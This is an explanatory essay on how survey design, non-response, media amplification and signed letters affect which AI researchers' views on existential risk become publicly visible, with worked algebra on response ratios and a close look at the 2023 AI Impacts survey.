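# How Selection and Media Attention Shape Which AI Researchers' Risk Concerns Become Visible

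## How researchers' opinions reach the public

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it may become, including about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Some well-known researchers think such an outcome is more likely than not, while others think it is close to impossible. Most of their colleagues have never stated a view in public.

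People outside the field still want to know what AI researchers as a whole believe. Katja Grace, who runs a recurring survey of AI researchers, notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured if nobody working in AI were worried. But no register of AI researchers exists, and nobody has asked them all. Outsiders know the opinions of those who answered a survey, spoke to a journalist, signed a letter or went public on their own.

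The actual share is the proportion of all AI researchers who are concerned about existential risk. The visible share is the proportion among researchers whose views outsiders can see through a given channel, such as a survey or the press. The two shares are equal only if concerned and unconcerned researchers are equally likely to be visible through that channel.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

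Both shares need a denominator, which in practice comes from whatever list of people a survey team can put together. Statisticians call the list from which the team draws its invitees the sampling frame. For the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six leading venues (five conferences and a journal) and found email addresses for 20,066 of them.

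*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey at University College London (the UCL survey) that took a different approach. The team listed everyone who had posted a paper in four AI-related categories of arXiv, a website where researchers share work before or without peer review. The list covered papers from January 2020 to February 2024 and included 165,226 people, about eight times as many as the venue list. It is longer partly because it spans four years instead of one, and partly because papers don't have to pass peer review to be included. It also includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI.

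Other definitions are broader. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* listed authors and speakers from 21 conferences, including the research conference NeurIPS and the AI in Finance Summit New York, and found 8,377 who lived in the United States. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* uses a commercial database that credits people for papers, datasets and models, and counts 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in the United States alone. The database omits China, which produced more AI publications in 2024 than any other country. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) studied a much smaller group and let people classify themselves. Of the 102 who called themselves AI academics or industry professionals, it kept the 76 who rated their own knowledge of AI at three or more out of five.

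The choice of whom to invite to a survey can favour one opinion. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports on an early questionnaire for 550 people and names the four lists they came from. One held the hundred most-cited AI authors and another the members of a Greek professional association. The other two came from conferences, including a 2012 meeting in Oxford on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Someone who travels to a meeting on the risks of AGI has already shown an interest in the question.

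The choice of venues seems to matter little among mainstream researchers. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers from six venues in 2023, but from only two of those in 2022. The 2023 respondents from those two venues had opinions very similar to those of the full group. This leaves open whether people outside the leading venues, such as a hospital statistician with one arXiv paper on image recognition, think the same way. Lists of researchers also go out of date. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), submissions to that conference rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, so a list of 2022 authors misses many of the people now in the field.

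### What counts as concern

Researchers can be concerned in at least three senses, and one person can meet one of them and fail another.

Most of the familiar percentages count a researcher as concerned if he or she gives an existential catastrophe at least some stated chance, so they depend heavily on the cut-off. Grace and colleagues asked how likely advanced AI was to turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as the example. About 58% of respondents gave that at least a 5% chance, 38% at least a 10% chance, and one in ten at least a 25% chance. When questions mentioned extinction or disempowerment more directly, the share giving at least a 10% chance rose to between 41% and 51%.

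The event being forecast matters as well as the cut-off. In May and June 2026, the panel behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. Such a catastrophe would count even if the survivors recovered fully, but a permanent loss of human control in which nobody died would not, so neither figure translates directly into a probability of existential risk.

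Concern can also mean naming existential risk as one's main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers by topic; 3.4% fell under existential risk. This question measures which worry a researcher ranks first. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance but regards criminal misuse as certain may well name misuse, while one who puts extinction at 1% may still name extinction because so much would be lost.

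Finally, a researcher may judge that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, as 9% did in the UCL survey. This judgment is only loosely related to how likely the researcher thinks disaster is. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views.

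The 38%, 9% and 3.4% figures do not contradict one another, although writers often present them as conflicting. They reflect different thresholds for who counts as a "concerned researcher", a term that has no fixed meaning unless the threshold is stated.

### Four channels

Surveys of AI researchers are subject to self-selection because invited researchers decide whether to reply, and their reasons may be related to their opinions. If those who don't reply think differently from those who do, the result suffers from non-response bias. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague so that views about risk would not drive the decision. Pew's team rewrote its invitations to stress the importance of the topic after a first round brought in very few interviews. That may attract people who already care about the topic, whatever their view of it.

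Looser recruitment can produce very different numbers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. They asked nearly the same extinction question that Grace and colleagues had used. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was about 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed. Self-selection explains only part of the gap. Kestin and Soares point out that most attendees were not academics, that the question told them to assume AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, that they chose from probability ranges instead of writing a number, and that AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

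Amplification is the repetition of some people's views far more often than others', and it begins once a survey is published. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how, in January 2024, headline writers reduced the 2023 AI Impacts results to a single claim, that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure was a median, so half of those who answered gave 5% or less, and many gave far more. It covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

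Press quotation depends on the researcher's willingness to talk and on the journalist, who decides whom to call, which sentence to print, and whether to call the same person again. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that, as a result, a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the public debate. Their colleague Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, complains of headlines full of warnings from AI "doomers", though the article itself opens by quoting one of those warnings. The UCL survey measured what researchers think, not what newspapers print, so evidence for the claim about newspapers has to come from counting who gets quoted.

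**Signed letters.** Signed letters show only the researchers who chose to sign. A missing name tells readers almost nothing about a researcher's views, because the researcher may not have heard of the letter, may dislike one phrase in it, or may worry about an employer's reaction. The best-known case is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It called for reducing extinction risk from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures don't exactly fit any of the three senses of concern, since a person could want extinction risk treated as a priority while thinking it quite unlikely. Agreeing with a statement is also much easier than signing it. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70%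 of American voters agreed with the same sentence.

Amplification works on letters through fame. Coverage dwells on the signatories whom readers recognise, and a doctoral student's name adds one to the total.

Some researchers state their views in interviews, talks, books or posts, often as a single probability of catastrophe from AI, which people in the field half-jokingly call p(doom). Published estimates cover nearly the whole range. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers the probability effectively zero. They volunteered their estimates rather than being sampled, and others then repeated the numbers. Wikipedia keeps a list of such estimates, but a researcher who thinks the question is too vague for a number has no obvious place on that list.

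Testimony also shows that researchers' concerns can stay hidden from the public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in physics and the Turing Award, resigned from Google to speak freely about AI risks, and it gives his estimate as 50%. While he was still at Google, the public did not have his resignation as a sign of any concerns he had.

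Evidence from different channels can include the same researcher's opinion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build such systems, supports its claim of a broad consensus in the field with the 2023 statement, a 20% estimate from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the 38% from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Bengio also signed the statement, and Grace and colleagues thank him by name among the survey's participants. The three pieces of evidence look independent but all include his opinion, although he was only one of the survey's 2,778 respondents.

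### From the visible share to the actual share

A short piece of algebra links what outsiders see to what researchers think. Let p be the actual share. Suppose that each unconcerned researcher has a probability v of becoming visible in some channel, and each concerned researcher a probability r times as large. The number r is the response ratio. Out of N researchers, the visible ones then include N × p × rv who are concerned and N × (1 − p) × v who are not. Dividing the concerned by the total, N and v cancel, and the visible share s is

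s = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

Solving for p gives the inverse, which runs from what outsiders see back to the actual share:

p = s / (s + r(1 − s))

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 100 are concerned, so p is 10%. If 18% of the concerned researchers answer a survey and 2% of the others do, r is 9, and 18 people from each group reply. The visible share is then 50%, five times the actual share, even though every respondent answered honestly and the survey team reported the answers correctly. Putting s = 50% and r = 9 into the inverse formula returns the original 10%.

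Because v cancels, a low response rate does not distort the result by itself, but it does leave more room for distortion. No group can respond at more than 100%, so r cannot exceed 2 if half of the unconcerned researchers reply, but it can reach 50 if 2% do.

The ratio r can also be less than 1. If the two response rates in the invented field are swapped, so that 2% of the concerned researchers reply and 18% of the rest do, the replies come from 2 concerned researchers and 162 unconcerned ones, and the visible share falls to 1.2%. The same formula therefore describes a field in which worried people keep quiet because they fear for their jobs or believe that nobody agrees with them. The table gives the visible share for two invented values of p.

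| Response ratio r | Visible share if p = 10% | Visible share if p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 86% |
| 3 | 25% | 67% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 1/3 | 3.6% | 18% |
| 1/9 | 1.2% | 6.9% |

In real channels, some factors raise r while others lower it, and the r in the formula is their net effect. Grace thinks that researchers who specialise in AI safety are probably more likely to answer the AI Impacts survey, which would raise r. But respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, and people with that background replied at only 84% of the average rate, which lowers r.

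The visible share alone is not enough to tell which case applies. If half the voices in a channel are concerned, the actual share could be 10% with r = 9, 50% with r = 1, or 90% with r = 1/9. Treating the share seen in a survey or newspaper as the actual share assumes that r is 1.

The formula needs some care when applied to the press. The same people are quoted again and again, so the share of quotations differs from the share of people quoted. If concerned researchers are three times as likely as others to be quoted at all, and those who are quoted appear three times as often, the ratio of appearances is 9, which is the number to use for the share of quotations. If 10% of researchers are concerned, they then account for half the quotations, as in the invented survey.

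The inverse formula does not work for a letter about extinction risk. Almost no one who rejects the letter's message will sign it, so the visible share is close to 100% and r is very large, whatever the actual share may be. A letter does set a minimum for the actual share, but that minimum depends on who counts as a researcher. A thousand signatures from AI researchers would be 5% of the 20,066 authors for whom Grace and colleagues found an email address, but only 0.6% of the 165,226 on the arXiv list.

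## Three accounts of the gap between visible and actual concern

Measuring the response ratio r directly would require the opinions of researchers who never answer surveys, sign statements or speak publicly, which are unavailable. People who argue about r therefore reason from how researchers reach the public, and they come to three different answers. On the inflation account, worried researchers are much easier to hear than their colleagues, so r is well above 1. On the hidden-concern account, worried researchers have the most to lose by speaking, so r is well below 1. On the small-bias account, r stays close to 1 in a carefully run survey, and the main weakness of the numbers is that little thought went into them.

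### Inflated concern

The inflation account starts from unequal reach. Jack Stilgoe and Cian O'Donovan, who study science and technology policy at University College London, call the ability of a prominent few to shape a debate "discursive power". Tech Brew (2025) quoted their team's complaint that researchers' views are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". The team counted company heads, AI evangelists and self-proclaimed experts among those voices.

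For several years the most prominent warnings about AI came from outside the field. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces how statements about AI as an existential threat, made by eminent scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018, influenced government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Specialists in AI were largely absent from the debate. This is good evidence that fame determines whose concerns are heard. But the study covers the years before Hinton and Bengio, who built much of the field, began to warn the public, and it doesn't establish what the absent specialists thought.

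Alarm also makes a better news story than doubt. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and persistent critic of AI alarm, opens her Freethink article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* with the June 2023 cover of TIME magazine, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY". She traces such coverage to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, and to the rationality community, a loose group interested in clear reasoning and, very often, in the dangers of AI. She wants reporters to tell their readers about this connection.

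In April 2026 Weiss-Blatt accused a documentary, *The AI Doc*, of false balance because it gave the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky similar standing. The charge holds only if the evidence lies overwhelmingly on one side. If that evidence includes what most AI researchers think, Weiss-Blatt is assuming the answer to the question in dispute. Weiss-Blatt also introduces Yudkowsky as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction and leaves out his two decades of writing about AI risk.

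Weiss-Blatt also points to money. In *2023*, her Techdirt review of that year, she follows calls for a moratorium from the mass media through lobbyists to politicians, and says effective altruists had put half a billion dollars into the field since 2014. By November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), she had documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a halt, and had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors that includes the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited her work when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

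Some of the money pays directly for amplification. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a campaign group, together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a video creator drew 1.6 million. The same article reports that for a decade donors also funded training for people who went on to jobs in AI labs and universities, which complicates the argument. Researchers who became worried on a funded fellowship add to the actual share of worried researchers as well as the visible one, so a map of donors cannot separate amplification from a real increase in concern.

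Supporters of the inflation account extend the argument to surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the AI Impacts series, and that its questions treat researchers as forecasters, which leaves them little room to describe their worries in other ways. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, partly because the questions never specified a mechanism for extinction. If sceptics decline for such reasons and worried researchers don't, the survey overstates concern. These two cases show that this happens but not how often, and van Erven's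 answers are in the data.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell identified a different weakness in the 2022 edition, which campaigners had used to claim that half of all AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction. According to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, 738 people took the survey, 162 of them answered the question about humans failing to control AI, and Mitchell pointed out that only 81 gave 10% or more.

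The small number of responses is less of a problem than it seems. Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that her team asks a random subset of respondents most questions, so that one survey can cover more ground, and that nearly everyone who sees a question answers it. By the usual formula, a random sample of 162 of the 738 respondents estimates the share among all 738 to within about seven percentage points. Random assignment doesn't show whether those 738 resemble the thousands who ignored the invitation.

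Finally, people who are unconcerned about AI have little reason to say so. Someone who thinks AI may end humanity has a motive to write an article, sign a letter or fill in a long questionnaire. One respondent answered the UCL survey's question about worries with "Nothing, it's just a software," and people with that view seldom seek publicity.

The UCL team describes a debate that highlights extreme promises as well as extreme threats, which makes the direction of the distortion less certain. If journalists and social media favour both ends, researchers in the middle disappear from view, and the visible share of concerned researchers may be too high or too low, depending on which end gets more attention. LeCun, for example, is prominent and dismisses the risk.

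### The certainty trough

The UCL team's confidence that ordinary researchers differ from the famous ones rests partly on an older idea from the sociology of technology. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) asked how close knowledge of a technology affects confidence in it. MacKenzie, who had earlier studied nuclear missile guidance systems, thought it too simple to assume that the people closest to a technology trust it most and those who know little about it fear it.

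His alternative is a curve that plots people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from the place where knowledge about it is produced. Uncertainty is high among the engineers who run the tests, because they know how many judgement calls went into each result. It falls among people one step away, such as managers and users, who are committed to the technology but don't see those judgement calls. It rises again among outsiders who distrust the institution or back a rival technology. The dip in the middle is called the certainty trough.

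Applied to AI, the curve suggests that confident forecasts of salvation or doom come from executives, evangelists and commentators one step removed from the research, while working researchers have doubts. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the hypothesis that "distance lends enchantment", which is sociologists' phrase for the same effect.

The support is weak. The survey shows that researchers differ from one another in what worries them, but each of them could still be quite sure of their own view. Its statistical comparisons split respondents by gender, sector, optimism, attitude to the public and belief that AGI is inevitable, none of which measures how close someone is to building AI systems. Sector is a rough substitute, and the results are mixed. Respondents in firms were more likely than others to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), as one might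 expect of people who see the technology's flaws up close. But they were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, a kind of reassurance that, based on MacKenzie's curve, one would expect from people a step further from the technology.

The curve also tracks confidence, which doesn't directly predict concern. A researcher who is unsure how AI will turn out can't easily rule out a catastrophe. If builders are uncertain, few of them should put the chance of extinction at zero or 99%, and many should choose something like 5% or 10%. The AI Impacts median of 5% fits that pattern well. So the certainty trough may explain why researchers dislike confident predictions of doom, but it gives no reason to think most of them consider doom impossible.

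It is also hard to decide who counts as close to the technology. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, found that producers and users of a climate model were hard to tell apart, since people at several sites build such models, and that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their models' shortcomings. AI research divides its labour in a similar way. An engineer who trains a model, an academic who tests the finished product and a theorist who studies why training works are each close to the technology in one respect and far from it in another. Hinton spent decades on the methods behind today's systems but no longer works at a company that builds them, so it is unclear where he falls on the curve.

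### Hidden concern

The hidden-concern account starts with employees of AI companies. Its best-known statement is the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. On this account, the people who know the most capable systems best work for a small number of firms, which can bind them with confidentiality agreements and with non-disparagement clauses that forbid current or former employees to criticise the company. Staff often receive part of their pay in shares, so if they warn the public they can lose their jobs and, if the warning frightens investors, some of their savings.

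University researchers face lighter penalties that also discourage them from voicing concern. A lecturer who raises the subject of extinction may be ridiculed by colleagues who associate it with science fiction and who may sit on the next hiring or grant committee. Professional habit adds to the pressure. Climate scientists appear to have leaned towards cautious predictions on subjects such as Arctic ozone loss because their profession values restraint and dispassion. People who study this tendency call it "erring on the side of least drama".

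Researchers who speak despite all this have unusually little to lose, because they are famous, rich or retired, or have already resigned, as Hinton did. On this account, each of them represents a number of others who share the same worry but still have jobs to lose.

Researchers can face consequences for speaking publicly about risk even when their employer permits it, as a case from September 2026 shows. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, posted that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people treated it as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. Colleagues who saw this reaction learned that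 the public might mistake a sincere warning for incompetence or salesmanship. However, Hubinger did speak under his own name while employed at Anthropic.

The UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, usually cited as evidence for inflation, also gives some support to hidden concern. The team warns that as companies come to dominate AI research, their interest in secrecy could make researchers' voices harder to hear. More than 75% of the survey's respondents worked in universities, so it included relatively few of the people whom contracts are most likely to silence.

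Still, restrictive contracts don't necessarily lower r, because a non-disparagement clause binds both employees who think the company's product is dangerous and those who think its claims about future superintelligence are nonsense. The clause lowers the visible share only if it silences worried employees more often than sceptical ones, and this may differ between employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly gives a numerical estimate of the danger, so employees there might find it harder to say that the risk is overblown than that it is serious. Employees of a company whose leaders dismiss the risk would face the opposite pressure.

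The weakest step is the inference from one speaker to many silent colleagues, because the argument gives no way to estimate how many there are. Ten resignations with public warnings could reflect ten worried people or ten thousand. If fear keeps researchers quiet, they should express more worry in surveys that don't publish names, which remove most of the risk of being honest, than they do under their own names. They appear to do so, since 38% of respondents in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave extremely bad outcomes a 10% chance and far fewer AI researchers have done so publicly. Fear could explain the difference, but so could the other two accounts.

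### Selection that changes little

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, accept that people's opinions affect whether they answer a survey, but doubt that the effect is large when the survey is designed to limit it. They argue that views about extinction can influence the decision to respond only if the invitee expects questions about extinction. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress". Some people will recognise the organisers or remember an earlier round, but Grace expects them to be few in a worldwide survey.

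If sceptics recoiled from the subject once they found out about it, many would quit on reaching the extinction questions, but hardly any respondents did. This defence isn't perfect, because Dietterich read the questions before declining. But few people can do the same, since the survey requires an answer after its first three pages and only the third mentions extinction.

Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. The survey asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, and she looked only at those who answered "a little" or "very little", which meant they had discussed it a few times at most. Such people are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire because they are worried about AI. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.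 The median was also at least 5% among respondents from industry, those from universities, and those who had studied in the United States, Europe or Asia. Christiano adds that a threefold difference in response rates would cut the share of concerned researchers roughly in half, but a difference that large seems implausible to him because the invitation was so vague.

A steady median is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents favour round numbers, and when many of them answer exactly 5%, the median can stay there even if the make-up of the sample changes considerably. For example, Grace assumes as a worst case that the least concerned respondents were the ones who dropped out or skipped the question, shifts the median accordingly, and still gets 5%. But the share of researchers above 10% could change a good deal before the median moved.

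The argument also applies only to surveys that conceal their topic. A journalist looking for a quotation about extinction knows whom to call because those people's opinions are public, and people deciding whether to sign a letter can see its message in the first line. Grace and Christiano could therefore be entirely right about the questionnaire even if Weiss-Blatt is right about the newspapers.

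They think the larger problem is that most respondents hadn't considered the risks carefully. Only 10.3% said the impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Christiano thinks typical machine-learning researchers, like most of the public, haven't thought seriously about the effects of AI, and that their first reaction is to find a range of bad outcomes plausible. Dietterich, on the opposite side of the argument about the survey, likewise told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents had performed a careful risk analysis. Grace replies that even rough guesses from thousands of researchers refute the assumption that nobody in the field is worried.

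This agreement between critic and defender complicates all three accounts. The formula that links visible and actual shares requires each researcher to be either concerned or not, at some stated threshold, before anyone asks. If many researchers form a probability on the spot, in response to a particular wording, then the actual share depends partly on the question, and correcting for selection would not recover an opinion they already held.

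### What silence can show

Most AI researchers say nothing in public about extinction, and supporters of both the inflation account and the hidden-concern account cite this as evidence. The first group argues that people who believed their field might kill everyone would speak up, so the silent researchers must be unworried. The second argues that the silent researchers are worried but afraid to speak. The number of silent researchers does not favour either explanation.

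Suppose that 1,000 researchers in a field of 10,000 are concerned at some agreed threshold, and that 1% of the other 9,000 speak in public, which makes 90 unconcerned voices. If concerned researchers are nine times as likely to speak as the others, 90 of them do and 910 stay quiet. They then make up half of the public voices and 9.3% of the silent researchers. If they are instead one-ninth as likely to speak, about one of them does and 999 stay quiet. They then make up one in 91 of the public voices and 10.1% of the silent researchers.

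The people who speak up are very different in the two cases, but the silent groups are almost identical. When nearly everyone stays quiet whatever they believe, a person's silence is almost no evidence of what they believe. People can also be silent for reasons unrelated to worry or fear. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey because she generally doesn't answer e-mails from strangers who ask her to do more work.

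Researchers' silence is easier to interpret when the consequences of speaking out change. If researchers who leave a company, win a permanent post or get out of a restrictive contract then begin to voice worries they had kept to themselves, fear was holding them back. If they stay silent or start complaining about hype, fear of sounding alarmist probably wasn't what kept them quiet. A better test would be to ask the same people about their concerns twice, once with their names attached and once anonymously.

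### Where the accounts part

The three accounts can all be true, each of different channels, because r is a property of a channel, not of the whole field. They conflict when their supporters make claims about the same channel, and those conflicts are over a few factual questions.

One question about surveys is whether worried researchers still respond more often than others when the invitation hides the topic. The inflation account requires their response rate to be well above that of other researchers, while Grace and Christiano expect the two rates to be close. Another question is how much the answers depend on the wording. If most respondents are guessing, rewording a question could change the share who report concern more than any plausible difference in who replies. It also matters whether thinking about AI risk makes researchers more worried or whether worried people choose to think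 about it. If thinking about the risk increases worry, researchers who have thought little about it are less worried than they would be on reflection. If worried people choose to think about it, the specialists the public hears most are a self-selected group, as the inflation account holds.

Surveys cannot show whether reporters return to the same few worried people more often than to the same few dismissive ones, or how many of the researchers who declined to sign a letter about extinction agreed with it.

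The hidden-concern account depends most on events inside companies and careers. Its supporters expect researchers to give warnings after a contract ends or a job becomes secure, and expect junior researchers to admit more worry in private than in public. They also expect researchers to underestimate how many of their colleagues are worried, since each hears little worry from the others. If inflation is the larger effect, researchers should instead overestimate their colleagues' worry, because they read the same headlines as everyone else.

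## Do worried researchers answer surveys more often?

About 85% of the researchers who received the 2023 AI Impacts survey never replied, and their views on extinction are unknown. Supporters of the inflation account assume that nonrespondents worry less than respondents, while Grace and Christiano expect the two groups to be much alike. The published details of the survey's recruitment are enough to put some limits on the difference.

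### From 20,066 addresses to 2,778 replies

Grace's team began with email addresses for 20,066 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team put the addresses in random order and drew two pilot groups of 1,003 from the top of the list, offering payment to only one. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered everyone, including the unpaid pilot group, $50 or an equivalent charity donation. The team sent most invitations on 15 October 2023, followed up with four reminders, and closed the survey on 24 October.

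Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459. The team received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%, counting anyone who answered at least one question. It expected the questions to take about 16 minutes, so the payment came to almost $190 an hour.

The invitation was vague about its topic, but it included some of the organisers' names, their affiliations (the University of Oxford, the University of Bonn and AI Impacts) and links to earlier surveys in the series. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients who followed the links or remembered an earlier survey could have worked out the topic. They add that this has become more likely over time because the earlier surveys attracted a lot of attention.

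The 38% figure for extremely bad outcomes comes from a question in which every respondent divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. At the end, each respondent also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction or disempowerment. The share who gave at least a 10% chance was 41% when the question set a 100-year limit, 47% when it set no limit, and 51% when it named human inability to control AI as the cause. Most of the argument about non-response concerns this 10% threshold, so "concerned" here means giving such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

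### What a 15% response rate allows

Suppose, in round numbers, that 40% of respondents are concerned. Respondents make up 15% of the people invited, so concerned respondents make up 6% of invitees. The share of all invitees who are concerned is then 6% if every non-respondent is unconcerned and 91% if every non-respondent is concerned. Without some assumption about the people who didn't reply, the survey shows only that the share lies between those two figures.

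The actual share of concerned researchers could be as low as 6% only if all of them replied and about 10% of the others did, which would make the response ratio r slightly above 10. It could be as high as 91% only if every unconcerned researcher replied and about 7% of the concerned ones did, which would make r about 1/15. It is hard to imagine a vague email about AI progress having either effect.

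Some critics think a response rate this low disqualifies the survey anyway. When Grace posted the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on a forum, a commenter called lilly replied that response rates below about 70% raise concerns about non-response bias. Lilly noted that the medical journal JAMA asks for more than 60% and the BMJ for more than 65%.

A higher response rate narrows the range of possible errors. At 60%, with the same 40% of respondents concerned, the worst-case range would run from 24% to 64%. But the actual error still depends on r. If 30% of researchers in a field are concerned, and 60% of the concerned researchers answer a survey but only 30% of the others do, the response rate is a respectable 39%, and the visible share is 46%. Raising the response rate can even make a survey less accurate if the extra replies come mostly from people with one opinion.

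The 15% response rate is also fairly ordinary. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. An American survey of life scientists got 15.7%, and the UCL survey of AI researchers got 4%. Lilly replied that hardly any of those surveys can have paid so well, which makes 15% look less impressive. Lilly also suggested paying perhaps $100 to a random sample of about 4,000 researchers instead of $50 to everyone. Grace answered that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate, which lilly found hard to believe.

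Payment affects who replies as well as how many do. Christiano points out that if people take the survey largely for the money, their decision depends less on their views about AI and more on their income. That would tend to bring in students and academics and leave out well-paid company staff.

### Who replied

To see whether this had happened, the team drew random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not, and used public information to guess each person's gender, region, employer type, citation count and the year they started a PhD. The table shows the groups with the largest shortfalls, the response rate each shortfall implies, and what the survey found about that group's answers.

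| Group | Response compared with the overall rate | Implied response rate | How the group's answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry staff | 61% | 9% | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment 5%, the same as for academics |
| Women | 66% | 10% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| 1,000 or more citations | 69% | 10% | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% of everyone |
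| People in Asia | 84% | 13% | Median 10% for those with Asian undergraduate degrees, 5% for those with European or North American ones |

Response rates differ widely between groups, but correcting for this would change the results very little. For example, if women make up 10% of those invited, which is about their share of the samples, they make up 6.6% of respondents. Even if the share of concerned researchers were 20 percentage points lower among women than among men, weighting women by their share of those invited would lower the overall figure by less than one point. Doing the same for people in Asia would raise it slightly.

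Margaret Mitchell, the Hugging Face ethicist who ignored her invitation, suggested to Scientific American that such surveys attract people with less email to answer and people keen to be heard, which means more junior researchers. The citation figures support her claim about who replies, but seniority made little difference to the answers. AI Impacts reports on its page about the survey that 56% of respondents with at least 10,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or more. Length of service mattered somewhat more, as the figure was 48% among those with at least 20 years in their current field.

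These demographic comparisons don't measure whether worried researchers replied more often. Two professors of the same age, in the same country and with the same number of citations can disagree completely about extinction risk, and if only the worried one replies, the comparison will show no imbalance. A demographic check detects bias in opinion only to the extent that demographic traits predict opinion. In this survey they hardly do, so correcting for them changes little, and a sample that matched the invited researchers on all these traits could still be badly skewed in its opinions.

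Mitchell also criticized the sampling frame. The six venues don't include FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. People who publish only there had no chance to reply, and no amount of follow-up among the 18,459 would reveal those people's views.

### Where sceptics could have left

More direct evidence comes from tracing the several points at which an unconcerned researcher could have dropped out of the data. The published counts put a rough limit on the effect of most of them.

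In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace estimates that around 15% of the people who opened the survey looked at the questions and left without answering any. That would be about 490 of some 3,270 people. If all 490 were unconcerned, the concerned share among everyone who opened the survey would be 32% instead of 38%, so reactions to the opening pages could have raised the reported share by at most about six percentage points.

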